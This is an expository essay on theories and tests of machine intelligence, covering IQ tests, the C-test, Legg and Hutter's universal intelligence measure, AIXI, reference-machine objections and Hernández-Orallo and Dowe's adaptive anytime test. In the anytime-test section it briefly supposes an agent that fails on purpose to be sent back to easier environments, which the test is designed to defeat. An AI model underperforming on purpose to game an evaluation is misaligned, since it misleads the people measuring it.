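# Universal intelligence, psychometric theory and the case for interactive tests of AI

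## Static and interactive tests of intelligence

Intelligence tests turn performance on a standard set of tasks into a score. Psychologists have given them to people since 1905, when the French psychologist Alfred Binet produced the first modern one, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long wanted similar tests for machines. Most tests for people and machines are static, meaning that the problems are fixed and the answer to one has no effect on the next. A few theorists hold that measuring general intelligence requires an interactive test, in which the subject acts, receives feedback and can adapt. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined a machine's intelligence as its expected success across all computable environments. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, tried to turn a similar definition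 into a practical test. François Chollet later treated intelligence mainly as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and based the ARC-AGI puzzles on that idea.

### Testing what people know and how they learn

Binet designed his test for children who had trouble learning. It had thirty short tasks, such as counting coins, comparing weights and remembering digits. Lewis Terman of Stanford University revised it for American children as the Stanford-Binet. David Wechsler thought Binet's tasks were unfair to deaf people and non-native speakers, so he added non-verbal problems such as picture completion. John Raven wanted a test that depended less on culture, so he designed progressive matrices, in which the subject sees a short series of shapes and picks the one that continues it.

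Legg and Hutter accept these tests for use on people, whose scores are stable and predict school results well. But they object that a static test measures learning only indirectly. People who learn well have usually learned a lot, and the test measures what they have learned. But a person with a great capacity to learn and very little schooling may know few of the answers. If intelligence means the capacity to learn, that person's low score is an error.

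Psychologists have a remedy called dynamic testing. The tester acts as a kind of teacher, setting a problem, telling the subject how the attempt went, and then setting another on which the subject can use the feedback. The method was still not well established by 2007, because it takes far more of the tester's time and because more interaction gives the tester's biases more chance to affect the result. Legg and Hutter argued that, for machines, using a program as the tester can avoid both problems.

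Testers can't explain a task to a rat, or to a machine that may not understand language. Animal psychologists instead use food to reward the behaviour they want, and Legg and Hutter borrowed the idea of using rewards. But the subject must then work out what the task is as well as how to do it, so a bad score may mean only that it never found out what the tester wanted.

### Agents and environments

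Automating the tester requires a description of testing that assumes almost nothing about the subject. Legg and Hutter took this description from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. The system under test is called the agent, and the program that tests it is called the environment. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats.

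Their example is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the player guesses, before the coins settle, whether there will be no heads, one or two. A correct guess wins both coins, and a wrong one wins nothing. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the winnings are the reward. Whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so "one" is the best guess and earns 50 cents a round on average. If each coin lands heads more than two times in three, "two" becomes the better guess, and an agent that keeps count will discover this and switch. It would take more than one round to tell that agent from one that always guesses "one".

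The exchange produces a history $o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 \ldots$ of observations, rewards and actions. The agent is a function $\pi$ that gives the probability of each possible action given the history so far, and the environment is a function $\mu$ that does the same for the next observation and reward. Neither function describes the internal workings of the agent or the environment, so a person pressing keys and a lookup table both qualify as agents.

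Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also distinguish passive from active environments. In a passive environment, the agent's actions can affect its rewards but not its observations. The coin game is passive because a bad guess loses money but doesn't change the next toss. In a maze, which is active, each step changes what the agent sees next, so the agent has to plan. This distinction is different from the one between static and interactive tests. The coin game is passive but still interactive, since it gives feedback and rewards an agent for adapting.

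### Grading a problem by its complexity

An IQ score compares a person with other people of the same age. Machines have no such reference group, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) point out in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that "average machine" means nothing. A programmer could easily write a machine that fails the easy items and solves the difficult ones. A meaningful measure of difficulty for machines therefore has to be based on the problem itself.

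When a test asks people to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, and its fifth value is 58. The test-maker marks 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler. This applies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits.

Kolmogorov complexity makes "simplest" exact. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object:

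$$K_U(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $x$ is the object, written as a string of symbols, $p$ is a program, $\ell(p)$ is its length and $U$ is the computer that runs it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long string of coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

The computer $U$ is called the reference machine, and the length of the shortest program for a string depends on which machine is chosen. For example, the shortest program for 1010101010101010 has one length in Lisp and another in a language with a built-in command for alternating digits. Any universal computer can simulate any other, so the lengths given by two reference machines differ by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of the program that does the simulating. This amount is negligible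 for a very long string, but it can account for most of the measured length for a series of ten letters.

Nor can anyone compute $K$ in general. A shorter program may still be running when the search stops, and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever finish. Leonid Levin's variant, $Kt$, gets round this by charging for time:

$$Kt_U(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) + \log_2 \mathrm{time}(U,p,x)\}$$

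If one program of 20 bits produces a string in 1,024 steps and another of 25 bits produces it in 8, adding the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the length gives 20 + 10 = 30 for the first and 25 + 3 = 28 for the second. The longer, faster program therefore has the lower total under $Kt$. Once any program is known, only a finite number of others could have a lower total, and a computer can check them all. Using the logarithm is justified because a blind search that tries every program, giving more time to the shorter ones, needs about $2^{\ell(p)}$ times the running time of $p$ to find $p$. The logarithm of that product is $Kt$, so the measure estimates how hard it is to find a pattern from scratch, and each extra bit doubles the search time.

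### The C-test

Hernández-Orallo turned this mathematics into the first working intelligence test of its kind, with Minaya-Collado in 1998 and in a fuller paper in 2000. He called it the C-test, for comprehension. As in part of an IQ test, the subject sees a row of letters and supplies the next one, but the items are generated differently. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) describes the original procedure, in which programs for a minimal computer produced the letter series and an enumeration of short programs determined the difficulty of each series.

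The series a, d, g, j has complexity 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has complexity 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between two series, one running backwards from a and the other forwards from a in steps of two. The series c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has complexity 14 and continues with d. The test used complexities from 7 to 14 because its makers found simpler series trivial and more complex ones very difficult.

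An item also had to be what Hernández-Orallo calls unquestionable, meaning that no program of similar length fits the visible letters but continues them differently. The series a, b, b, c, c fails because two rules fit it and neither is clearly simpler. It could be one a, two b's and three c's, which makes the next letter c, or one a followed by every later letter twice, which makes it d. Many published IQ items would presumably fail too. The requirement also reduces the problem of choosing an arbitrary reference machine, though Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concede that it does not remove it.

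The score adds up the subject's success rate at each difficulty. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, writes it as

$$I(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} h^e \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Hit}(\pi, x_{i,h})$$

where $h$ is the difficulty, $N$ the number of series at each difficulty, and Hit is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The exponent $e$ sets how much extra weight the difficult items get; at zero, all difficulties count equally.

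People who took the test did worse as complexity rose, and their scores correlated with their scores on a conventional IQ test. It is unclear how much weight this deserves. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call the correlation high, while Hernández-Orallo calls the results preliminary. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe the experimental procedure as amateur, give neither a coefficient nor a number of subjects, and note that many other difficult tasks correlate with IQ. The decline with complexity is the more interesting result, because the difficulty values were calculated without any human data.

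### A program that passed IQ tests

The next step was to give the C-test to machines. Before that happened, a student project showed that a short program could score close to the human average on IQ tests. The program, described in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003), had about 960 lines of Perl code and averaged 96.27 on twelve tests, against a human average of about 100. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests from books by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and 59, 60 and 84 on three others that relied more on language and general knowledge.

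The program used simple methods. It searched each question for keywords to identify its type. For a number series, it tried arithmetic progressions, geometric progressions, Fibonacci series and a few more. To find letters that end one word and begin another, it ran through a list of 25,143 words. Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of the questions into a format that the program could read. When it could not handle a question, such as one with pictures, they gave it the score that guessing would earn on average. So the score of 96 overstates what the program did by itself. But a third-year undergraduate wrote it as a quarter of a semester's work, and more effort would surely have raised the score.

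The program could answer IQ questions, but nobody considered it intelligent. A person who does well on number series can generally do many other things well, so employers and schools can learn something useful from a sample of such questions. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* that this relies on an unstated assumption that the person taking an IQ test is not just a collection of special-purpose routines for answering IQ questions. The assumption holds for people and even for apes, but a programmer can quickly violate it by writing such routines.

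Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue against keeping only the items that the program fails. They say those items would measure only the current gap between people and software, as the distorted letters on a website's login page do, and would need replacing whenever the software improved.

Their own C-test turned out to be vulnerable too. The Perl program solved some of the test's high-complexity items and could score slightly better than people overall. It could do this because its author had built in the common patterns, whereas $Kt$ measures the work of finding a pattern from scratch. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) adds that if arithmetic and geometric series make up a good share of the sampled items, a program that knows only those series will get a good share of the marks. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo insist that the mathematics still holds, but the plan to use the C-test to measure machine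 intelligence failed.

### Harder items or another kind of test

Static tests of this kind have since returned. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on problems of increasing complexity. Hernández-Orallo objects that its fixed stock of mostly binary sequences allows rival continuations. He has produced a successor to the C-test that uses a language model as the reference machine. Its items draw on general knowledge; one runs H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, the first letters of the chemical symbols in order. An item's difficulty is the information content of the smallest hint that lets the reference model continue the series, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model goes through on the way. With a small model, Qwen3-14B, as the reference machine, 51 of 151 generated items passed every filter. Across twelve language models, the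 rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, and even the strongest models failed the hardest items.

That is good evidence that a static test can still grade present-day systems, and a program with a few hundred lines of series rules would fail most of these items. The choice of reference machine still matters, though, since only 32 items passed when the smaller Qwen3-8B filled that role. The subject's only task is still to continue a series.

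Sanghi and Dowe had drawn a different lesson from their program. They noted that the questions in an IQ test depend little or not at all on earlier answers, whereas the judge in Alan Turing's imitation game, who questions a hidden human and a hidden machine, can follow up on any answer. Hernández-Orallo had already sketched an interactive C-test in 2000, for subjects that cannot understand written instructions. The examiner would present the series one at a time and reveal the right answer after each guess, though Hernández-Orallo added that "rewards and penalties could be used instead". He did not fully develop the idea at the time.

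Such a test would let the subject learn as it went along, but the environment would remain passive, because no guess affects the series that follows. Legg and Hutter's objection to the original would therefore still apply. They write that to succeed in the world, one must be "more than an insightful spectator" and choose actions with their consequences in mind. But an active environment is not enough. Chess is one, and IBM's Deep Blue played it superbly, yet a change to the rules would have left the machine useless until its engineers modified it. Researchers lacked a range of active environments wide enough that nobody could program in the answers beforehand, and a practical way to run an agent through them. When Hernández-Orallo and Dowe tabulated the existing work in 2010, they listed the C-test as the test for passive environments and put a question mark for active ones.

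## Legg and Hutter: success across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter addressed the shortage of active environments by using every environment that a computer could run. They began with psychologists' definitions of intelligence, such as W. F. Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience", and looked for common features. Nearly all the definitions treat intelligence as a property of an individual dealing with something outside itself. Most also include success, which implies a goal, and learning, which implies that the individual doesn't know the situation in advance. Combining these features, they defined the intelligence of an agent as its "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

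They deliberately left out any list of particular abilities. Any ability that helps an agent reach its goals will raise its score, whether that is memory, planning or something people lack.

### From the sentence to the formula

In this framework an agent's goal is to collect reward, so its success in an environment is the reward it collects there. Which of two agents does better can depend on how many cycles are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent has 90 and the second has 36, but beyond 640 cycles the second has more.

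Researchers in reinforcement learning usually deal with this by discounting, which shrinks each reward by a fixed factor for every cycle of delay. With a factor of 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter object that some task will always need a longer horizon, and that a free parameter would give them many definitions of intelligence when they wanted one. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, had already chosen another solution, which was to admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. Each environment then has its own time preference built into its payments, and the value of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is just the expected total:

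$$V^\pi_\mu = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

The cap also stops one environment with endless rewards from outweighing all the others. Legg and Hutter address the objection that a cap is unrealistic because the universe doesn't limit rewards. They argue that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, like the pain of touching something hot, rather than something the universe provides, so whatever interprets that state can keep rewards within the cap.

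Legg and Hutter treat an environment as a rule that assigns probabilities to observations and rewards. Most such rules have no finite description, so no computer could run them. Legg and Hutter therefore include only the rules whose probabilities a program can compute. Random environments still qualify, because a program can compute that a fair coin has a one-half probability of landing heads even though it can't predict each toss. The restriction also excludes no known law of physics.

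Infinitely many environments remain, and they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor to set the weights. If simple environments count for more, the measure will on average reward agents that favour simple explanations of what they have seen. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight, which gives the formula for what they call universal intelligence:

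$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^\pi_\mu$$

Here $E$ is the set of computable environments with capped rewards and $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment.

Legg and Hutter measure expected success over many environments rather than the outcome in one, because an intelligent choice can turn out badly. In one of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying yes wins the note, and by the thirteenth any sensible player says yes every time. The questioner then shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A player who had not noticed the pattern might say no and survive, but Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the intelligent answer.

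Legg and Hutter weight each environment by its complexity, which is different from its difficulty. An environment that produces an intricate stream of observations and gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex but very easy. An environment is difficult if even the simplest good strategy for it is complex. Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about how the environment works, so Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. As a result, very simple environments determine nearly the whole score, which *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) lists among the measure's faults.

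Suppose there are only three environments, two simple ones with $K$ = 3 and $K$ = 5 and a chess-like game with $K$ = 20. A learner earns 0.9 and 0.8 in the simple ones and 0 in the game, while a specialist earns 0 in both simple ones and 1 in the game. The learner's score is 0.9/8 + 0.8/32, or about 0.14, and the specialist's is 1/1,048,576, or about 0.000001.

Legg and Hutter reach the same conclusion about Deep Blue without calculating anything. They compare it with a very basic agent that keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation, follows the table nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. This agent would lose every game of chess, but it would pick up simple regularities in many environments, so its $\Upsilon$ is higher. It would still fail in an environment that rewards an action only when it differs from the previous one. A version that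 remembers two cycles would succeed there, so it ranks higher still. Legg and Hutter don't know where a human would rank, because much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses.

### Predicting and acting

Legg and Hutter criticised the C-test for using only passive environments, and the formula makes the criticism more precise. Predicting a sequence is a special case of acting in an environment. The action is a guess at the next symbol, a correct guess earns a reward, and the guess has no effect on which symbol comes next. The ideal method for this case is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. An agent in an active environment also needs to predict, but prediction alone isn't enough because the agent's actions affect what happens next.

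In their main example, an agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest or climb. Resting gives a small reward and climbing gives none. After a climb, the agent slides down in the next cycle whatever it does, and receives sixteen times the reward for resting in that cycle. All rewards halve from one cycle to the next, which keeps the total under the cap. Even so, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom except when it climbs at random, however accurately it predicts that reward. It will climb if it instead adds up its predictions for the next two rewards.

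The agent also has to explore. Someone predicting a sequence sees the next symbol even after a wrong guess, but an agent sees only what follows from the action it took, so an agent that has never climbed has no data about sliding.

Strictly, the slide is passive in Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's sense, because it gives the agent no observations to affect. But like a maze, it requires planning, because one action changes the rewards available to later ones.

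This is a good argument for including active environments in a definition of general intelligence, but it doesn't show that a finite interactive test would separate agents better than a static one. A test can use only a small sample of environments, and drawing them from a wider range doesn't make the sample more informative. An environment defined by a randomly chosen short program, for example, may give every agent the same reward. And if the better predictors among the agents tested are also the better planners, a set of letter series could rank them correctly with much less effort. An interactive test has a clear advantage when an agent predicts well but plans badly, like the short-sighted agent at the foot of the slide. Finding out how often that happens in real systems would take experiments.

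### AIXI, the highest scorer

Hutter had already defined AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible $\Upsilon$. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis and giving simpler ones more probability. After each cycle, it uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the hypotheses that predicted what happened. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and responses, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

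AIXI has no separate rule for exploring. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that it tries an unfamiliar action when the information is likely to bring enough reward later, and stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about the environment. AIXI earns the highest weighted average reward across environments, but not the most in every one, since a chess specialist could beat it at chess before it had learned the game.

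AIXI's top score is unsurprising, because its starting probabilities are the same as the weights in $\Upsilon$. Nor is the score independent evidence for the measure, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from a ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed around AIXI. No computer can run AIXI, which would need the value of $K$ for every environment, but it is useful as an upper limit. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, place it at the far end of a scale that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence, though they say their use of the score is "not literal".

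### Objections to the definition

$\Upsilon$ is not computable because $K$ is not. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test, and compare it with the definition of randomness. An infinite sequence is random if it has no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people run a set of statistical tests. But if passing those tests were the definition, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Sanghi and Dowe's program did much the same with IQ tests. The reply is good, but someone else still has to build the test. Legg and Hutter suggest sampling environments at random and replacing $K$ with a computable measure such as $Kt$, which has its own problems.

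Some critics, including Edmonds, argue that the No Free Lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in this theorem that all optimisation algorithms do equally well when averaged over all finite problems. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem requires weighting all problems equally, which $\Upsilon$ doesn't do.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that every agent gets exactly the same score if environments have a finite number of internal states, none of which ever recurs, and all environments of the same size have the same weight. For each environment that gives a reward of 1 for some action in some state, there is another that gives 0 at that point and is otherwise identical. Because the state never recurs, no agent can learn which of the two it is in.

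So a useful measure has to favour some environments over others, and that choice needs a defence. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning*, defend a bias towards simplicity on the grounds that it allows an algorithm to succeed in all "interesting" domains. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

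Two philosophical objections concern what happens inside the agent. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. John Searle imagined a person in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Both philosophers deny that the systems' intelligent behaviour is enough. Legg and Hutter say they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a table. If understanding improves performance in some environment, $\Upsilon$ already reflects the improvement, and if it makes no difference anywhere, it has no practical importance.

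The formula does allow a lookup table like Block's to score highly. Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a table of AIXI's opening actions can score arbitrarily close to AIXI if it covers enough of them, because discounting leaves little reward for later. But even with only ten possible responses from the environment in each cycle, the table would need $10^{20}$ entries for the twenty-first action alone.

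*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) avoids the result by relating a system's outputs to the length of its description, so a table that needs a separate entry for each output scores low. Legg and Hutter would call that a measure of efficiency, which they deliberately left out and Chollet later made central. Legg and Hutter's answer to Block and Searle seems sufficient for anyone who wants to know what a machine can do.

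### The choice of reference machine

The invented learner scored higher than the specialist on one reference machine. Suppose that on another machine the shortest programs for the two simple environments are 12 and 14 bits long, and the shortest program for the chess-like game is 2 bits long, as if the game were a built-in command. The learner's score drops to about 0.0003 and the specialist's rises to 0.25. The specialist now scores higher, although both agents behave exactly as before.

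The program lengths have changed by at most 18 bits. Theorists of string complexity can usually ignore a constant like that because most of their inequalities hold only up to an additive constant, as *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) notes. But the weights in $\Upsilon$ are powers of two, so a change of 18 bits multiplies the weight of the chess-like game by about 260,000. Most programs that simulate one machine on another are far longer than 18 bits.

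Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machines were simple, but they didn't prove it.

Hibbard showed that a reference machine can be built to make $\Upsilon$ depend almost entirely on any one chosen environment. The machine produces that environment from the one-bit program "1", and every other useful program must start with a long string of zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of one half, and with ten or more zeros all the others together have less than a thousandth. An agent's $\Upsilon$ is therefore roughly half its score in the chosen environment. If that environment is chess, Deep Blue is close to the most intelligent agent possible. AIXI can score lower than another agent if the environment punishes AIXI's first moves and rewards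 the other agent's. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that AIXI is guaranteed the maximum $\Upsilon$ when it and the measure share a reference machine.

Leike and Hutter went further, with Hutter now criticising his own measure. For predicting a computable sequence of bits, they write, the reference machine hardly matters, because changing it changes the limit on the number of wrong guesses only by a constant. They show that no such guarantee is possible for AIXI. Take any policy that a program could carry out, such as "do nothing". Then imagine an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but pays zero for ever once it does anything else. If $\xi$ is the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments and $\nu$ is this punishing one, Leike and Hutter can build a new mixture

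$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$$

in which $\varepsilon$ is as small as they like. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, AIXI starts out treating the threat as 100 times as probable as the ordinary mixture. Disobeying has an expected reward of less than 0.01 out of a possible 1, so AIXI will do nothing for as long as that promises more than 0.01. It will also never discover that the threat is empty, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ give identical observations and rewards until the agent disobeys. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

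It follows that an AIXI built on one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when $\Upsilon$ uses another, and that any computable policy scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. For some versions of $\Upsilon$, therefore, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent behaviour possible. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

### The search for a natural machine

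Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but know of no principle that would rule them out. Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation gives no stable answer. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translation programs to and from a standard machine, but someone has to choose the standard, and the rule might not exclude the dogmatic prior. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the rigged machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The program for translating the other way is longer because it has to include the policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" adds very little length.

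Hibbard proposed using an ordinary programming language with numerical operations and limiting program length. Short programs in such a language tend to respond smoothly to an agent's actions, somewhat like the physical world. This choice is sensible, but it depends on a judgement about which world matters.

Later work has mostly dealt with the agent or with prediction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that more exploration can reduce the harm a bad prior does to AIXI. One way to explore is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Exploring more can improve the agent, but its score still depends on the machine used to define $\Upsilon$.

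Averaging over all the machines doesn't help either. Young (2026) proved in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that, for prediction, a weighted mixture over all universal machines is equivalent to some single machine. The mixture can adjust its weights to fit a set of data, but it isn't obvious what data a definition of intelligence should use for this. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that researchers agree on one machine. That would make their scores comparable, but it wouldn't show that the agreed ranking was the right one.

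In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argues, more radically, that it makes no sense to rate software apart from whatever interprets it. He would also replace simplicity as the guide to good hypotheses with "weakness", which means preferring, among the policies that fit the known examples, the one that rules out the least. But his proof that this is the best choice applies within a fixed vocabulary for describing the world, so he seems to replace the choice of machine with a choice of vocabulary.

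Legg and Hutter have moved somewhat closer to their critics' view. With Genewein and colleagues, they write that the choice of machine may be more than "a theoretical nuisance" in practice, and suggest training a system on as much data from interesting sources as possible. They also consider limiting the tasks to those of "current and future human interest", or giving those tasks more weight. Either change would bring back some of the human judgement that Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid by starting from computation. Anyone building a test has to make such a judgement anyway, because a test can run only some of the environments.

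## Hernández-Orallo: from a definition to a usable test

Legg and Hutter had suggested sampling environments at random and replacing $K$ with a computable measure. In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argued that such a test would waste most of its time, and they designed an alternative.

### Why random sampling fails

Under the weights in $\Upsilon$, an environment with a complexity of 1 comes up half the time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that about 16 environments, those with a complexity of 4 or less, have roughly 95% of the weight, so a genius who was bad at very simple things would get a low score. Removing repeated environments from the sample hardly helps, because the sample then runs through the environments almost in order, starting with the simplest.

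*Intelligence via ultrafilters*, by Samuel Alexander, gives a version of the objection that doesn't rely on such tiny programs. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet they barely affect an agent's score. He would drop the weights and hold an election in which each environment votes for whichever agent earned more in it, however small the margin. The rule for deciding which sets of environments win is a mathematical object called a free ultrafilter. Logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but that nobody can exhibit one, so Alexander's method is no use for testing.

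Giving complex environments more weight would not be enough either, because they can still be easy. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe one in which an agent sees only simple surroundings unless it performs a particular sequence of actions, which leads to an intricate world. If the sequence has 20 steps with two choices at each, an agent acting at random will find it about once in a million attempts.

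Environments that ignore what the agent does are also common on many reference machines, because a program that always gives the same reward is very short.

### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore filter the environments first, requiring each one to be reward-sensitive. Whatever the agent has done so far, it must still be able to choose between two courses of action that bring different total rewards within a set number of steps. This excludes environments with constant rewards or dead ends, but it allows irreversible mistakes. An agent may go through the wrong door and never get back, as long as its actions behind the door still affect its rewards. Draughts fails the requirement because some positions are lost whatever the player does, but it would pass if losing later earned more points.

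Environments must also be balanced, meaning that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and an agent acting at random can expect 0. In one example, a white ball and a black ball lie in two of three cells, and a robot presses one of three buttons to choose a cell. It earns 1 for choosing the white ball's cell, −1 for the black ball's and 0 for the empty one. The white ball is in the first cell half the time, and a robot that always presses the first button averages 0.5. A robot that always presses the second button, or always the third, averages −0.25. Random pressing averages 0, and a robot that looked for the white ball would average 1.

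This replaces Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward. Under the cap, most of the reward tends to come in the first cycles, before the agent has had time to learn, and the average reward per cycle shrinks towards zero as the test goes on.

For complexity, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe adapt Levin's $Kt$:

$$Kt^{\max}_U(\mu,n)=\min_p\left\{\ell(p)+\log_2 \max_{i\le n} t(p,a_{1:i})\right\}$$

Here $p$ is a program for the environment $\mu$, and $t(p,a_{1:i})$ is the time it takes to respond after the actions $a_1$ to $a_i$. The formula assigns higher complexity to an environment whose slowest response in the first $n$ cycles takes longer. Without the limit $n$, an environment that had to check whether ever larger numbers are prime would have no finite complexity.

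The test then adapts to the agent. Psychologists already had computerised tests that choose harder or easier questions according to the answers so far, usually starting in the middle of the range. An unknown agent could have any ability and any speed, so the anytime test starts with a complexity $\xi$ of 1 and a time limit $\tau$ of one microsecond. It picks an unused environment at that level, runs it until the time is up and calculates the average reward $r$. Then it updates both settings:

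$$\xi \leftarrow \xi\left(1+\tfrac{r}{2}\right), \qquad \tau \leftarrow 1.5\,\tau$$

A reward of 0.8 at level 10 moves the agent up to 14, and a reward of −0.5 moves it down to 7.5. The agent's score is its average reward over all the environments so far, so the tester can stop at any time and still have an estimate. This average also reflects the level reached, because the rewards determine the level. An agent that earns 0.5 in each of twelve consecutive environments goes from level 1 to nearly 15.

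Two details of the test are meant to prevent cheating. An agent might do well in easy environments, then narrowly fail on purpose to be sent back to more easy ones. Since the difficulty level changes in proportion to the reward, a large drop in difficulty requires large negative rewards, which lower the score. A fast agent might also act at random until it got lucky and then stop. The test therefore counts a smaller share of the actions the longer the agent has been idle. If the agent takes ten actions in the first ten seconds of a 100-second run and then stops, only the first one counts.

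The treatment of speed is harder to accept. The first 34 environments take about two seconds altogether, so a person would presumably score 0 in all of them. Someone who then averaged 0.5 in the next twelve would score only 0.13 overall after about four minutes. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe intend speed to matter less as the test goes on, and they offer a second version that counts steps instead of seconds. An agent that does badly on the first version and well on the second is slow but intelligent.

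### Twenty people and a simple learning program

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified version of the test to 20 staff and PhD students from a university department and to Q-learning. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each state.

Each test had seven exercises, in spaces of three to nine cells connected at random. Two objects called Good and Evil moved around the cells, repeating a fixed sequence of moves and leaving positive and negative rewards. The subject could see everything but had to work out which object was which and where they would go next. Subjects had 20 steps in the smallest space and 80 in the largest. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols that didn't reveal which object was Evil. Q-learning received the same information as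 data.

Q-learning earned an average reward of 0.259 and the people 0.237, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both did worse as the objects' movements became more complex. The researchers estimated this complexity by compressing the sequence of moves, and its correlation with reward was −0.444 for Q-learning and −0.257 for people.

The trial was too small to show that people and the program were equal, and it favoured the program. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning on similar environments and kept the best. The program also started each exercise afresh, while people may have carried over ideas from the last one. The difficulty did not adapt to the subject either. But people can do vastly more than Q-learning, and a valid test of general intelligence ought to show a large gap despite these handicaps. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that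 their test was probably not general enough. They suspected that the choice of environments was the cause, since favouring short programs produces simple patterns and little rich interaction. They wanted more environments in which other agents react and knowledge builds up.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) wrote more bluntly in *On the universality of cognitive tests* that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly". The prototype had feedback, planning and active environments, which the C-test lacked, but a simple program still matched people on it. So making a test interactive isn't enough to make it valid.

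### Running random programs

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, stayed closer to $\Upsilon$. They wrote environments in BF, a programming language with only eight commands, and generated programs by picking symbols at random until they drew one that marked the end of the program. Shorter programs are more likely to come up, so they get more weight without anyone having to calculate $K$, which saves a great deal of computation. Finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the C-test had meant running more than two trillion programs.

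Legg and Veness score an agent by its average reward over the sampled programs and call this score its Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps to respond. They run each program twice, the second time with its rewards reversed, so that random behaviour averages zero.

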